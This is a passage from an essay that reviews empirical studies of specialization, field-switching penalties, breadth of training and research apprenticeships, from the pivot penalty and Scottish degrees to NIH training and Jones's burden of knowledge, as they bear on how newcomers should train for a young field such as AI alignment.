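A larger study, in biomedicine, also favors specialists. In *Scientific rewards for biomedical specialization are large and persistent*, de Rassenfosse, Higham and Penner (2022) followed 29,197 researchers, dividing their careers into three-year periods. For each period they measured how heavily a researcher's papers concentrated on particular subject headings, relative to how common those headings were in the literature. They then compared each researcher's more specialized periods with their less specialized ones, which removes the fixed differences in ability that could distort a comparison between groups of people.

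An increase of one standard deviation in specialization was associated with about 25% more citations per paper. The figure could reach 75% early in a career and declined with experience. One likely reason is that a newcomer who keeps writing on the same few topics becomes known to the people who work on them, while an established researcher can take a reputation into a new area. If so, some of the extra citations come from being noticed rather than from doing better research. The citation advantage may also be smaller in a young field with only a few hundred researchers, where a newcomer can become known without specializing much.

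The early-career figure is weaker evidence for early specialization than it looks, because the sample includes only people who eventually published at least 100 papers and so again leaves out those who failed. In the ETH Board's *The days of the generalist are gone. Long live the specialist!*, de Rassenfosse himself warns that specialists can pursue dead ends or master technology that becomes obsolete. Both risks are presumably higher where nobody yet knows which topics will last.

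A specialist in this study may have broad training. A researcher who always works where Alzheimer's disease, electrophysiology and drug discovery overlap counts as highly specialized because the same headings recur, but she may have needed training in several disciplines for that work. De Rassenfosse and colleagues did not compare fast-moving areas with slow ones, and they suspected that the benefits might differ in mathematics, where teams are smaller and people publish less.

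### What this implies for young fields

The mathematicians' results suggest that the pace of a young field matters more than its age in deciding whether specialists or generalists do better. Researchers in a fast-moving field have plenty of new material close at hand, so they gain less by importing ideas and miss more by working outside the field. Specialists should therefore do better there, despite the common assumption that new fields favor generalists because they can bring in ideas from many places. That assumption should hold in young fields that are moving slowly.

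This is a useful correction, but it applies more to how people work than to how they train. Everyone in the sample had already published several papers in theoretical mathematics. Most had presumably taken graduate courses well outside their own subfield, so even Anna would have had a broad mathematical education before she settled on Fourier analysis. The study compares trained mathematicians who went on to work narrowly with those who worked more widely. Either group can include both entrants from another field and field-trained researchers.

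The mechanism does give early specialization some support. If researchers in a fast area benefit most from deep knowledge of it, a student who spends years in another discipline delays acquiring that knowledge while the frontier moves further away. Agrawal and colleagues found that mathematicians in the areas with the most Soviet work became more specialized after 1990 and that their teams grew more, from an average of 1.34 authors to 1.78, compared with 1.26 to 1.55 in the other areas. They interpret this as a response to having more to learn. The larger teams also suggest that a fast field can get some of its breadth from collaboration, so no member has to train in everything.

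A specialist in Fourier analysis in 1990 had mastered more than a century of theory, and that knowledge let her see where a Soviet theorem would fit. But a very new field has little theory to master, so the specialist's advantage should be smaller at the beginning and grow as results accumulate.

Soviet mathematicians had already found the new results, so Western mathematicians mainly had to absorb and extend them. The study depended on the results coming from outside, because otherwise the specialists' own success might have sped up their areas. In a young field, however, researchers have to produce most of the new ideas themselves. Using a new result quickly is a different skill from starting a line of work that others will follow, and the study is much more informative about the first.

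Mathematicians also agreed on what counted as a proof. Once a Western specialist had checked a Soviet theorem, she could safely build on it. In a field without settled methods, some new results will be wrong and researchers may disagree about which ones, so being first to build on them is less of an advantage. There, the standards of evidence that Kuhn thought must come from outside may be worth more than detailed knowledge of the latest papers. Teodoridis and colleagues make a related exception for scientific revolutions, in which a field's basic assumptions change and specialists' skills may stop helping them. They write that they "make no strong claims of generalizability." A young field may go through several such revolutions before it settles.

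Borjas and Doran's evidence on doctoral students is the closest these studies come to beginners. Students whose advisers were Soviet émigrés later published 0.2 to 0.3 more papers a year than other students, even within the same university. After 1992, students did worse if they had an American adviser whose topics overlapped heavily with the Soviets'. Good students and good advisers tend to find each other, so the advisers may not explain all of the difference. Still, both groups of students started out in areas that had sped up, and the ones who did well learned from people who already knew the new results. In a young field there may be very few such people, so a student who wants to specialize early should find out whether one of them would supervise her.

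## Changing fields in mid-career: what it costs and when it pays

American mathematicians who moved away from topics crowded with Soviet émigrés took longer to publish their next paper. Researchers in most fields lose something when they change topics, and they usually lose more the further they move. Hill, Yin and colleagues (2022) call this loss the pivot penalty in *Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology*. *Nature* published the final version in 2025 as *The pivot penalty in research*, with data on 25.8 million papers and 1.7 million patents. The figures below come from the 2022 working paper, which used 37 million papers and 1.8 million patents.

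The penalty affects both routes into a young field. Someone who trains in physics first has to pivot on entry, while someone who specializes early may have to pivot later if her topic proves unproductive.

### How far a paper lies from its author's earlier work

Hill and colleagues compare the journals that a new paper cites with the journals its author cited over the previous three years:

Φ = 1 − (N · P) / (‖N‖ × ‖P‖)

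N lists how often the new paper cites each journal, and P lists how often the author's earlier papers did. N · P is the sum of the products of the two counts for each journal. ‖N‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared counts in N, and ‖P‖ is the same for P. Φ is 0 if the new paper cites the same journals as the earlier papers in the same proportions, and 1 if it cites none of those journals.

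Suppose a physicist's recent papers cite *Physical Review Letters* 80 times and *Physical Review B* 60 times. Her new paper, on neural networks, cites *Physical Review Letters* 3 times and *Neural Computation* 4 times. Then N · P is 80 × 3 = 240, ‖P‖ is √(80² + 60²) = 100, and ‖N‖ is √(3² + 4²) = 5, so Φ = 1 − 240/(100 × 5) = 0.52.

That score doesn't necessarily indicate a big move, because the median paper in 2020 (leaving out work on COVID-19) scored 0.60. One paper probably cites too few journals to reproduce the mix of three years' work, even if its author hasn't moved. The measure is therefore better for ranking papers by distance than for identifying who has changed field. It also understates the move of anyone who keeps citing the old field's journals.

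### The size of the penalty

Hill and colleagues count a paper as a hit if its citations put it in the top 5% for its field and year. Of the papers closest to their authors' earlier work, 7.4% were hits, compared with 2.2% of those furthest from it. For patents, where they measured distance by technology codes, the rates were 8.0% and 3.8%. Papers further from their authors' earlier work were less likely to be hits in 93% of 154 scientific fields.

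Papers in the top 1% and the top 0.1% came even more disproportionately from authors who had stayed close to their earlier work, which is evidence against pivoting as a gamble with many failures and a few enormous successes. Reputation explains only part of the difference. When the same person published several papers in the same journal in the same year, and so had much the same audience for each, the penalty for pivoting was only about 28% less steep.

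The papers suggest another explanation. Those far from their authors' earlier work contained more unusual pairings of sources but were short on conventional ones, and Uzzi and colleagues had found that papers do best with both. Newcomers to a field seem to bring novelty but lack grounding. That lack should matter less in a field that has hardly any conventions yet.

The penalty has also grown over the past five decades, in 88% of the fields. Hill and colleagues think this fits with researchers specializing more as knowledge deepens, which leaves newcomers with more to learn. If so, the penalty, like the specialist's advantage, should be smallest in a field's first years. This is a prediction, because most of the 154 fields are presumably established.

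The main measure covers only the previous three years, so a physicist who stays in biology soon stops counting as someone who has moved. The penalty therefore applies to the first papers after a move. We can infer little from it about her tenth year in biology, which matters more to someone choosing how to train.

### Researchers who moved to COVID-19

When COVID-19 emerged in early 2020, no researcher had trained in it. By May, 4.5% of all new scientific papers were about COVID-19, and every field contributed some. Researchers moved unusually far from their earlier work to write these papers, with a median distance of 0.82.

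These papers were too recent to judge by citations, so Hill and colleagues scored each one by how often earlier papers in the same journal had become hits. COVID-19 papers did much better than other papers on this measure, but those furthest from their authors' earlier work did much worse than the rest. The furthest 45% appeared, on average, in lower-scoring journals than papers on other subjects whose authors had moved no more than usual. The pattern also held among papers by the same scientist, so a tendency for weaker scientists to move further cannot explain it.

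COVID-19 was new only as a topic, so outsiders' poor results there don't show that outsiders do badly in a brand-new field. Virology and epidemiology already had the methods, and people trained in them presumably had the least to learn. Researchers were also in a rush, and a cardiologist who turned to COVID-19 in March had no time to retrain before publishing in June.

The penalty is also likely to be smaller in a field without mature parents, because the hit rate compares papers only with others from the same field and year. It therefore measures newcomers against researchers already established in the field. If nearly everyone in a field came from somewhere else, newcomers are mostly competing with each other, and some of them must be in the top 5%. The penalty would become noticeable once the field had trained its own researchers.

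### Benefits that citations may miss

Kao and Reinstein (2025), in *Evaluation Summary and Metrics*, summarize a review of the working paper for The Unjournal, which organizes public evaluations of research. The evaluator praised the data and the breadth of the result but raised concerns about measuring distance by journals rather than fields, changes in what journals prefer, the timing of rewards, and benefits of pivoting that the analysis had not explored.

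The first is the least serious. Two journals can cover the same subject, so an author who switches between them will seem to have moved to a new subject. But the patent results don't depend on journals, and the penalty appeared in them whether Hill and colleagues used broad or narrow technology codes.

A better objection to the claim that deeper knowledge has increased the penalty for changing fields is that editors may have become less interested in work by outsiders, which would also increase it.

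Hill and colleagues also looked beyond academic citations. Patents were 43% less likely to cite the papers furthest from their authors' earlier work than the closest ones. Patents furthest from their inventors' earlier work were worth 29% less than the closest, judging by how the owner's share price moved when the patent was issued. So academics' bias against outsiders doesn't fully explain the penalty. Still, these measures don't count the benefit of a mover teaching new colleagues a technique that they then use in their own papers.

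Timing is the most important of the four for a choice about training. A researcher who pivots may write a weak first paper and a strong fifth one. By then, the method will classify the fifth paper as close to the researcher's earlier work, so its success will count in favor of not pivoting.

### Exploring first and then focusing

Research on the hot streaks that Güllich and colleagues mentioned somewhat supports this concern. Liu, Dehmamy and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the onset of hot streaks across artistic, cultural, and scientific careers*, studied 20,040 scientists, 2,128 artists and 4,337 film directors. They measured a scientific paper's impact by its citations over ten years, and assumed that each career has an ordinary level of impact and a higher one that lasts for a limited time.

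To identify a scientist's topics, they linked any two of the person's papers that cited a source in common, then looked for clusters in the resulting network. Each cluster counts as a topic. They measured how widely the person's work was spread over topics in a given period using entropy:

H = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + … + pₘ log pₘ) / log n

Each p is the share of a scientist's papers on one of m topics, and n is the number of papers. H is 0 if all the papers are on one topic and 1 if every paper is on a different topic. A scientist with five papers, two on each of two topics and one on a third, has an H of 0.66. If four are on one topic and one is on another, H is 0.31.

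The chemist John Fenn scored 0.55 before his hot streak, when he wrote about subjects ranging from excitation on hot surfaces to dimers (pairs of joined molecules). He scored 0.25 during the streak, when he was concentrating on electrospray ionization, a way of electrically charging large molecules so that chemists can weigh them. This work won him a Nobel Prize in 2002.

Liu and colleagues compared real careers with copies in which the hot streak began at a random time. Scientists' work was more varied than expected before a streak and much more focused during it. They then divided each career into periods of exploring, when entropy was above the person's own average, and focusing, when it was below.

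| What the scientist did | Chance that a hot streak began, compared with the baseline |
|---|---|
| Explored, then focused | 19.2% higher |
| Explored without focusing afterwards | Lower |
| Focused without exploring beforehand | Lower |
| Focused, then explored | No higher |

Neither exploring nor focusing was enough on its own, and the order mattered. Artists and film directors showed the same pattern, with increases of 20.5% and 13.8%.

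Liu and colleagues describe the effect as modest and the evidence as correlational. Part of the explanation is probably that success causes the focusing, because a chemist who has found something important will naturally write more papers about it. But the topic that scientists settled on was less likely to be the most cited or most popular of those they had tried, so they weren't simply following their best results. The sample includes only people with long careers, which leaves out those who explored, found nothing and left research.

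The result is compatible with the pivot penalty, because most exploratory papers may well do badly even if one of them leads to the topic that makes a career. But Liu and colleagues defined topics by clusters within one person's own papers, so a scientist can count as exploring widely without leaving her discipline. Both of Fenn's earlier subjects, for example, belong to physical chemistry. The finding supports trying several problems before settling on one, which a young field usually allows. It gives much less support to completing a doctorate in a different subject.

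### Combining disciplines

Other researchers combine fields instead of moving between them, which has a different drawback. In *Prominent but Less Productive*, a 2015 draft of an article published in 2017, Leahey, Beckman and Stanko studied 854 scientists at research centers funded jointly by the US National Science Foundation and industry. They scored about 32,000 articles by how many disciplines the references came from, how evenly the references were spread across those disciplines, and how different the disciplines were from each other.

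Leahey and colleagues found that a scientist at the 80th percentile for interdisciplinary work published 24 articles and received 297 citations, compared with 26 articles and 253 citations for one at the 20th percentile. Interdisciplinary scientists also had more hits and more flops. The citation comparison leaves out the citations lost by publishing less. When the researchers included this indirect effect in their model, the total effect of interdisciplinary work on citations was slightly negative.

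The lost papers seem to result mainly from delays before review, while people are planning and carrying out the research. Leahey and colleagues reached this conclusion after finding that, among 711 articles in two journals, the more interdisciplinary ones spent no longer under review. The loss was smaller for scientists who kept working with the same collaborators, presumably because they had learned to understand each other. Combining unrelated disciplines reduced output, but citing several related ones didn't.

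Scientists who wrote for several disciplines but kept each paper within one of them were, if anything, more productive than others. Combining distant ideas in the same paper therefore seems to reduce output much more than knowing about both disciplines does. In fields where mixing disciplines was normal, such as the life sciences, the loss was small or absent. The same may be true of a young field whose members come from many disciplines.

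Leahey and colleagues also mention a comparison closer to the two training routes. In a 2003 survey of American faculty, people working outside the field of their doctorate reported fewer publications than people who had stayed in it. This suggests that entrants from other fields are less productive. But the survey covers mostly old fields, and the same gap would appear if faculty changed fields because their first careers were going badly.

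### Who stays in research

Publishing two fewer papers is a small loss compared with leaving research altogether. In *Slow convergence*, Berkes, Marion and colleagues (2024) followed 154,021 people who received doctorates in biomedical fields between 1970 and 2013. They measured how interdisciplinary each person's work was around the time of the dissertation by the share of references outside a paper's main discipline. They counted a research career as over once someone had published nothing for five years.

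Half of the most interdisciplinary 1% of researchers had stopped publishing by year 8. Among those between the top 10% and the bottom 25%, more than half were still publishing after twenty years. The least interdisciplinary quarter also stopped sooner than this middle group, so moderate breadth went with longer careers than either extreme.

Weak papers don't seem to explain these departures. Interdisciplinary papers were less likely to fall in the bottom quarter by citations, although about two-thirds of this advantage came from the difference between papers with no references to other fields and papers with at least a few. Berkes and colleagues suspect the structure of universities is partly responsible. Departments hire and promote within disciplines, and most of the departures come early, as researchers move into faculty jobs and approach tenure. Some of those who stopped publishing may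 also have taken good jobs in industry, which these data count as exits.

Researchers who began within one discipline broadened their work over time, while those who began across several narrowed theirs. So the usual way to have a long interdisciplinary career in biomedicine was to become established in one discipline first. This can be consistent with the hot-streak result, in which people explored before they focused, because researchers can explore topics within a single discipline. A biologist who tries four topics in cell biology while citing almost nothing outside it would count as exploring in the hot-streak study and as disciplinary in this one.

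How far this applies to a young field depends on who employs its researchers. If the jobs are still in old departments, a researcher without a clear discipline has the same trouble as the biomedical graduates, and a doctorate in an established subject protects her from it. That protection matters less where new institutes do most of the hiring.

### Moving before the doctorate

A mathematics graduate could avoid a mid-career pivot by changing field early, while she has little expertise to leave behind. *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (Xiang, David and colleagues, 2026) examined 171,347 applications to doctoral programs at one large American university. In 38.5% of them, the applicant's last degree was in a different subject from the program.

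The average move was about as far as from physics to astronomy. After adjusting for grades, test scores and background, it was associated with a fall of 0.80 percentage points in the chance of admission, from a base of 15.0%. A drop of 0.06 in undergraduate grade average, on a four-point scale, was associated with the same fall. Among those who enrolled, students who had made the average move were 10.7% less likely to graduate at any given point in the program. They published about as much as their classmates and received about as many citations, and there was no sign that more of them were exceptionally successful.

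The move from psychology to neuroscience is about twice as far. If the models of Xiang and colleagues hold at that distance, people who make it would lose about 1.7 points in admission and have a 21% lower graduation rate at any given time. The admission penalty seemed to be about three-quarters smaller for applicants with a recommender in the new field, though this estimate was imprecise on the main measure of distance.

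The students who enrolled had passed a committee that was slightly harder on people changing subject, so they may have been stronger than their classmates in ways the data don't record, and the true disadvantage of changing could be larger. Even so, the disadvantage at this stage looks small next to the fall from 7.4% to 2.2% in Hill and colleagues' data, although the two studies measure distance and success differently. This favors going straight into the new field over finishing a doctorate elsewhere and then moving. The case is weaker where the new field has no doctoral programs, because these students had courses and supervisors to help them catch up.

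### Paying on entry or paying later

Researchers who train in another field incur the pivot penalty when they enter the young one. Those who specialize early avoid it at first but incur it later if their topic stops being productive. Entrants face this risk too, so a physicist who joins a young field and picks the wrong problem incurs the penalty twice.

The penalty therefore favors foundational training only if that training makes later moves cheaper. Let E be the cost of entry, k the number of times a researcher will have to change topic afterwards, S the cost of each change for a field-trained researcher, and F its cost for an entrant. The entrant comes out ahead when

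E < k × (S − F)

Suppose an entrant loses one year's output on entering the field, and at each later change a field-trained researcher loses two years' output and the entrant loses one and a half. With one change, the entrant's training saves half a year, which is less than the year lost on entry. With three changes it saves a year and a half, and the entrant is ahead. These numbers are invented, and they leave out the years spent on the training itself. Counting those years would considerably increase the number of changes needed for the entrant to come out ahead.

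In a young field, E is probably low for the first arrivals and should rise as the field matures. The number of changes, k, depends on how quickly topics die out, and could be high in a field without settled methods. Specialists did better than generalists in fast-moving areas of mathematics, but those areas remained active throughout the study.

The difference between S and F is the hardest to estimate. It should be largest when the earlier training is useful for many topics, as statistics often is, and it may be close to zero after a narrow thesis in solid-state physics. It also depends on how much of the field fails. If one topic fails, a field-trained researcher can move to a neighboring one, which she may know better than an entrant does. If the whole field collapses, only the entrant has an old discipline to return to.

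Berkes and colleagues provide a little evidence that early breadth makes later work across disciplines easier. Going from no outside references to only outside references would lower the chance of a poorly cited paper by about 11 percentage points for researchers who began within one discipline, and by about 12.5 for those who began more broadly. If the difference between S and F is usually that small, a field would have to change direction many times in one career before the penalty alone justified training elsewhere. A student can roughly estimate k by looking up what the field's main groups were working on five years ago and counting how many of those topics they have since dropped.

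## Two natural experiments: British degrees and research training for drafted doctors

A researcher who starts in a field that suits her will have fewer difficult changes to make later. It is hard to test whether choosing a field later leads to a better choice, because people who put off the decision may already be less sure of themselves. In Britain, however, when students chose depended mostly on whether they grew up in Scotland or in England and Wales.

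*Discovering One's Talent* (Malamud, 2009) compared people who graduated from English and Scottish universities in 1980. English students applied to study a single subject while still at school, and most universities made anyone who changed subject start again. Scottish universities admitted students to a broad faculty and had them study several subjects for two years before choosing one. Nineteenth-century laws had largely fixed the Scottish system, so it was not a response to what students wanted in the 1970s.

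Scottish degrees usually took four years and English ones three, but many Scots left school a year earlier, and the average graduate was about 22 and a half in both countries. Graduates of the two systems therefore differed in breadth but had spent roughly the same time in education, a comparison that hardly any other evidence on training allows. Some of the extra breadth came from school, though, because Scottish pupils needed exams in five or six subjects to enter university and English pupils needed two or three.

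### How long to sample before choosing

In Malamud's model, each course a student takes adds to her skill in that subject and gives her some evidence of her "match quality", meaning how well the subject suits her talents and interests. The evidence is noisy, since a bad lecturer can make a subject that suits her look like a poor fit.

Malamud's simulations used a total of 21 courses, which a student might divide between physics and biology. If she must choose after two courses in each, she takes the other 17 in her chosen subject and graduates with 19 courses in it. If she chooses after six in each, she graduates with 15. With the amount of noise he assumed, the early chooser would pick the subject that suits her better about 70% of the time and the late chooser about 78%. Choosing late therefore gives her a somewhat better chance of being in the right subject, but four courses' less skill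 in it.

Malamud proves that the best time to specialize comes later as match quality becomes more valuable relative to skill. In this example, suppose that a subject that suits her one standard deviation better is worth as much to her as 10 extra courses of skill. She should then take just one course in each subject before choosing. If it is worth 20 courses she should take two in each, and if it is worth 40 she should take four. (This ignores the possibility of changing her mind after she graduates.)

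When she does graduate, she can still take a job in the other subject. She will switch if

α × (m₂ − m₁) > β × (N − nk)

where m₁ is her latest estimate of her match with the chosen subject, m₂ is her estimate for the other one, α is the value of a unit of match quality, and β is the value of one course's worth of skill. N is the total number of courses, k the number of subjects, and n the number of courses she took in each before choosing. The right-hand side is the skill she would give up, which is 17 courses' worth for the early chooser and 9 for the late one.

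Students who specialize early are therefore more likely to have chosen the wrong field, but they also lose more by switching. If university mainly provides skills, graduates should switch more often in Scotland, where they lose less by doing so. If the match between student and field matters enough, they should switch more often in England.

### What British graduates did next

Malamud sorted degrees and jobs into 12 broad categories and counted graduates as switchers if their first job was in a different category from their degree, such as a physicist who became a programmer. Of the 10,455 English graduates, 49% switched, compared with 42% of the 3,427 Scottish graduates. The gap was about six percentage points after he adjusted for subject, school grades and family background.

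Some students had crossed the border, and undecided English students may have gone to Scotland because they could choose later there. When Malamud used students' home regions to correct for this, the gap widened to between 9 and 11 points. He found no clear difference between England and Wales, where students also chose early. He also found no clear difference between England and Scotland among people with postgraduate degrees, which required a specific subject in both countries.

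One alternative explanation is that Scottish employers cared more about hiring people with related degrees. In a smaller survey, the gap disappeared once Malamud adjusted for where people worked. He warns against drawing strong conclusions from this, because graduates who change field may also choose to work in a different place. In the larger dataset, the gap remained after the same adjustment.

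About 18% of Scottish students changed subject during their degree, compared with 7% of English students, although some of these changes may only reflect how Scottish universities recorded students who had not yet chosen. The Scots seem to have corrected their choices earlier, when they had less to lose by switching.

*Breadth vs. Depth* (Malamud, 2010) found no significant difference in average earnings between Scottish graduates, who had longer to choose a field, and English graduates, either in their first year or six years later. Switchers earned about 7% less than other graduates in the first year, but that gap had gone six years later. English graduates may have recovered most of what they lost by switching, or the benefits of a better match may be things other than money, such as more interesting work. The survey also included only about 200 graduates from the Scottish system, so it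 could have missed a modest difference in pay.

The market-design blog post *early and late matching to career* (2009) cites the result on switching as evidence that matching people to careers early can produce worse matches. This could become a problem in a young field if employers compete for students by recruiting them earlier and earlier.

### From jobs to research

Most of these graduates did not become researchers, and Malamud left out those who went straight on to graduate study. He did find that among people who took a further degree, Scots were generally no more likely than the English to stay in their original subject. He suggests that graduate study may reward subject-specific skill more than most jobs do. If that is right, the best time to specialize is earlier for future researchers than for future managers, and the main result makes waiting look better for future researchers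 than it is.

Students in a young field have more reason to wait before specializing, though. Malamud notes that a shorter period of experimenting is enough only for people who already have accurate information about what suits them, and few students have that information about a new subject. Specific knowledge also becomes outdated quickly in such a field, which lowers β. Malamud adds that students lose less by waiting when skills carry over from one subject to another, as mathematical skills often do.

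But Scottish students were sampling subjects they might later choose. A six-year doctorate in mathematics would teach a student a lot about whether mathematics suits her, but very little about whether AI alignment does. Malamud's results therefore support short trials of several fields more than long training in one, as does the search-and-match hypothesis.

### Doctors who went to Bethesda

The Associate Training Program of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) provides better evidence than Malamud's data on whether training can turn somebody into a researcher. The program brought recent medical graduates, usually after a year or two of hospital training, to the NIH campus in Bethesda, Maryland, to do research for two or three years. They worked under established scientists, often on problems they chose themselves, and could take evening courses in basic science.

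The program also counted as military service, which made it popular during the Vietnam War. About a fifth of eligible graduates applied in 1963, and by 1971 the share was close to 80%, according to anecdotal accounts. Many of these applicants had little previous interest in research. Anthony Fauci, who later directed the NIH's institute for infectious diseases, thought that without the program he would probably have practiced medicine in New York.

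In *Long-term Effects from Early Exposure to Research*, Azoulay, Greenblatt and Heggeness (2019) followed all the male graduates of American medical schools they could trace who had applied for the research training and reached the interview stage between 1965 and 1975. Of these 3,075 men, 1,929 attended and the other 1,146 were not selected. Historians had thought the records of the unsuccessful applicants had been destroyed until an archivist found boxes of their index cards in 2015.

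The draft widened the pool of applicants, but it did not randomize who got in. Those who attended had already published more (1.0 papers on average, compared with 0.6), and more of them belonged to an elite medical honor society (38%, compared with 26%). Azoulay and colleagues therefore estimated each applicant's chance of selection from his school, hospital, publications and other characteristics, and gave more weight to people whose outcome was unlikely. An unsuccessful applicant with an 80% chance of selection counts four times as much as one with a 20% chance, because he is more like the people who got in. For most outcomes, they made a similar adjustment for people who left research early.

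| Outcome | Attended | Not selected | Difference after adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| First job after training was in research | 69% | 46% | +17 points |
| Last job was in research | 52% | 30% | +19 points |
| Papers after training | 78 | 37 | +64% |
| Citations | 5,131 | 1,988 | +78% |
| NIH grants, in 2015 dollars | $12.4 million | $4.5 million | +85% |
| Trainees who later won a major NIH research grant | 0.76 | 0.21 | +62% |

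These are very large effects for two or three years of training. The abstract describes attendees as twice as likely to choose research, but it is the odds that doubled, and the adjusted gap of 17 points is more useful. Seven attendees won Nobel Prizes, and none of the others did.

Most of the gain was in quantity. Attendees published 64% more papers overall and 96% more papers in the top 1% by citations, so the share of their work that reached the top 1% was about a fifth higher. This suggests that the program raised productivity more than originality, although citations are a poor measure of originality.

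### Could the interviewers have spotted the future scientists?

The adjustment works only if the interviewers couldn't see promise that is missing from the records. Adjusting for the existing records reduced the estimated effects by a quarter to a half, so better records might reduce them further.

There is good reason to doubt that the interviewers could pick out future scientists. Donald Fredrickson, who helped to choose applicants and later directed the NIH, recalled that very few had done any research and that predicting who would become a scientist was extremely difficult. Harold Varmus, who later shared a Nobel Prize for work on the genetic origins of cancer, believed he got in partly because he had studied literature. His interviewer's wife was a poet who complained that her husband's colleagues seldom talked about books. Azoulay and colleagues also cite a medical school in Houston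 that had to admit 50 students it had rejected after interviews. Those students did about as well as their classmates.

The effect on papers was at least as large among the 1,837 applicants who had published nothing when they applied. Interviewers had the least evidence of research ability for this group, so the result somewhat eases the concern that they chose people who would have published more anyway. It also suggests that applicants did not need previous research experience to benefit.

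### Content, length and place

Many of the unsuccessful applicants trained in research elsewhere, so the estimates compare the NIH with the usual alternatives and probably understate the difference between research training and none. When Azoulay and colleagues left out 218 unsuccessful applicants who had gone straight from hospital training into independent careers, attendees still published 48% more papers than the rest. Attendees spent only about six months longer in training overall, so the quality or type of research training seems to have mattered a good deal.

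People who spent three years at the NIH published 106% more than those who didn't attend, while those who spent two years published 49% more. But much of this difference may be due to selection, because the first two years gave supervisors time to find out who was good and associates time to find out whether they liked research.

The advantage also shrank over time. The gain in papers was 77% for people who applied between 1970 and 1972, but 15% for those who applied between 1973 and 1975. The later gain could easily be chance, although trainees from that group were still more likely to start out in research. Azoulay and colleagues think the advantage shrank most likely because good research training had become available elsewhere. If so, where a newcomer trains should matter most while a field is young and few places have people who know how to do the work. Vincent DeVita, who helped to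 develop combination chemotherapy, had planned to stay at Yale for a fellowship but returned to the NIH because he found its cancer research far ahead of Yale's.

### A lasting style of research

The NIH deliberately put laboratories next to hospital wards, and its trainees learned to take questions from the wards to the laboratory and bring the answers back. There, Joseph Goldstein and Michael Brown met patients with an inherited form of very high cholesterol. They later traced the disease to missing receptors for low-density lipoprotein. This work led to statins and won them a Nobel Prize.

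To see whether this approach lasted, Azoulay and colleagues classified the later papers of the 2,584 applicants who continued to publish. Attendees wrote about 120% more basic science papers than comparable applicants, 54% more translational papers, which combine the study of disease with laboratory research, and 54% more reports of clinical trials. They also wrote 12% more clinical papers of other kinds, but that difference may be due to chance. By the measure Azoulay and colleagues prefer, attendees were no more specialized in their topics than the others, so the program seems to have changed their approach to research without narrowing their range of topics.

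Attendees also trained more people who went on to win major grants, and alumni were three times as likely as comparable medical faculty to become deans. Azoulay and colleagues conclude that the NIH's style became a model for training physician-scientists. That is plausible, but they classified the applicants' papers, not their students' papers, so they did not directly measure whether attendees passed the style on.

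A habit that lasts for decades helps only if it is good. The NIH had strong evidence that its methods worked, but in a field without settled methods, a short, intense apprenticeship might just as effectively teach an approach that the field later abandons.

### What the medical degree contributed

Nearly all the associates had finished medical school and some hospital training, but fewer than 4% held a PhD. Their foundational training was in medicine, and most learned to do research in the field they entered. They did well, which counts against the idea that newcomers must learn to do research in an old discipline before entering a new one.

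The study can't show how much the associates' medical education helped them. Everyone in both groups had it, so it can't explain the difference between them, but it may have been essential to both. A physician already knew a lot about disease, and may have noticed questions while treating patients that a biology graduate would have missed. To measure the effect of medical education, researchers would have to compare the associates with people who spent the same two years at the NIH without a medical degree.

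The study also does not show whether longer research training would have been better. Azoulay and colleagues did not compare the associates with graduates of the NIH program that funds combined medical degrees and doctorates. In *Replenishing the physician-scientist pipeline in the post–late bloomer era*, an address to fellow physician-scientists, Kelly (2024) considered this program the most important of those the NIH started during the profession's early expansion, which he called its "late-bloomer" era.

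Even the shorter NIH stay lasted two years, nearly nine times as long as one of today's twelve-week alignment fellowships. The dozen associates who left within a year did not clearly do better than those who never attended, but the group is too small to show how long a stay must be to help.

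## Physics: the first years of quantum mechanics and the rushed training after 1945

The doctors who went to Bethesda learned to do research in two or three years. How long newcomers need to train depends partly on how much is already known in their field, which usually grows. But in the 1920s, quantum mechanics made some of the older knowledge in physics less important, and people in their twenties did work that won Nobel Prizes. After 1945, the American government wanted many more physicists quickly, and universities narrowed what they taught as they took in the extra students.

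### The burden of knowledge

The economist Benjamin Jones (2008), in *Age and Great Invention*, treats the length of training as a trade-off. In a simple version that ignores changes in ability with age, a researcher's lifetime output is

Output = f(E) × (T − E)

where E is the number of years she trains, T is the number of years she has for training and research together, and f(E) is what she can produce in a year after that much training. Another year of training takes away a year of research, so it has to make the remaining years more productive. If she has 30 years left, it pays off if it raises her output in each of the other 29 by more than 1/29, or about 3.4%. If she has ten years left, it must add more than 11%, which is one reason people who expect AI to advance quickly are tempted to skip it.

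The value of another year of training depends on where the frontier is. If researchers must learn subjects A, B and C before they can solve problem X, the next generation must learn X as well before they can go further. Jones calls this growing requirement the burden of knowledge. It falls only if a new theory makes some of the old material unnecessary.

Newcomers can respond by training for longer or by learning a narrower part of the subject. Jones relates the two by

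E = b × D

where D is the depth of knowledge in the field and b is the breadth of what one person masters. If D grows by 40% and people lengthen their training from six years to seven, each of them masters a part one-sixth narrower than before. They then need colleagues who know the rest, so teams grow.

Jones (2008), in *The Burden of Knowledge and the "Death of the Renaissance Man"*, found all three changes in American patents from the last quarter of the twentieth century. The average age at first patent rose by 0.66 years per decade. The average team grew from 1.73 inventors in 1975 to 2.33 at the end of the period, and people who invented alone became about 6% less likely per decade to switch technological field between patents. The age figures are the weakest, because Jones could find birth dates for only about a quarter of the inventors he searched for, and they were not a random sample.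 The records of inventors' names began in 1975, so he also had to guess who was new, and he counted only people who first appeared after 1985, at ages 25 to 35.

Jones was surprised to find that the average age at first patent was about 29 in 31 of 36 technological categories, even though teams were about twice as large in drugs as in amusement devices. The age limits must hide some of the differences, although he reports the same result with other limits. He suggests that people avoid a field that demands extra training unless it also pays more, so training time evens out across fields and inventors in deep fields master a smaller part of their field.

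If this applies to research in general, newcomers to a young field should train for about as long as newcomers to an old one and finish knowing a larger share of their subject. That favors breadth, but only in the subjects the new field draws on. Aircraft, Jones's example, depend on fluid mechanics, thermodynamics and materials science. A thesis in one of these on a problem unrelated to aircraft would take years and add little useful breadth.

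Jones found that the average age at which Nobel laureates and famous inventors did their best-known work rose by about six years over the twentieth century, partly because the whole population grew older. After adjusting for this in American data, he estimated that these laureates and inventors became active in research at about 23 in 1900 and about 31 in 2000, and that they did not become more productive later in life to make up for the delay.

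Jones used the world wars to test whether the training was necessary. Laureates who were between their first and higher degrees when a war broke out finished the higher degree about two years later than others. After the Second World War, their prizewinning work also came two or three years later, but the First World War had little effect on its timing. Jones concludes that people had to make up the training they missed. But universities may simply have insisted on the degree, whether or not the research required it.

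### When the frontier came closer

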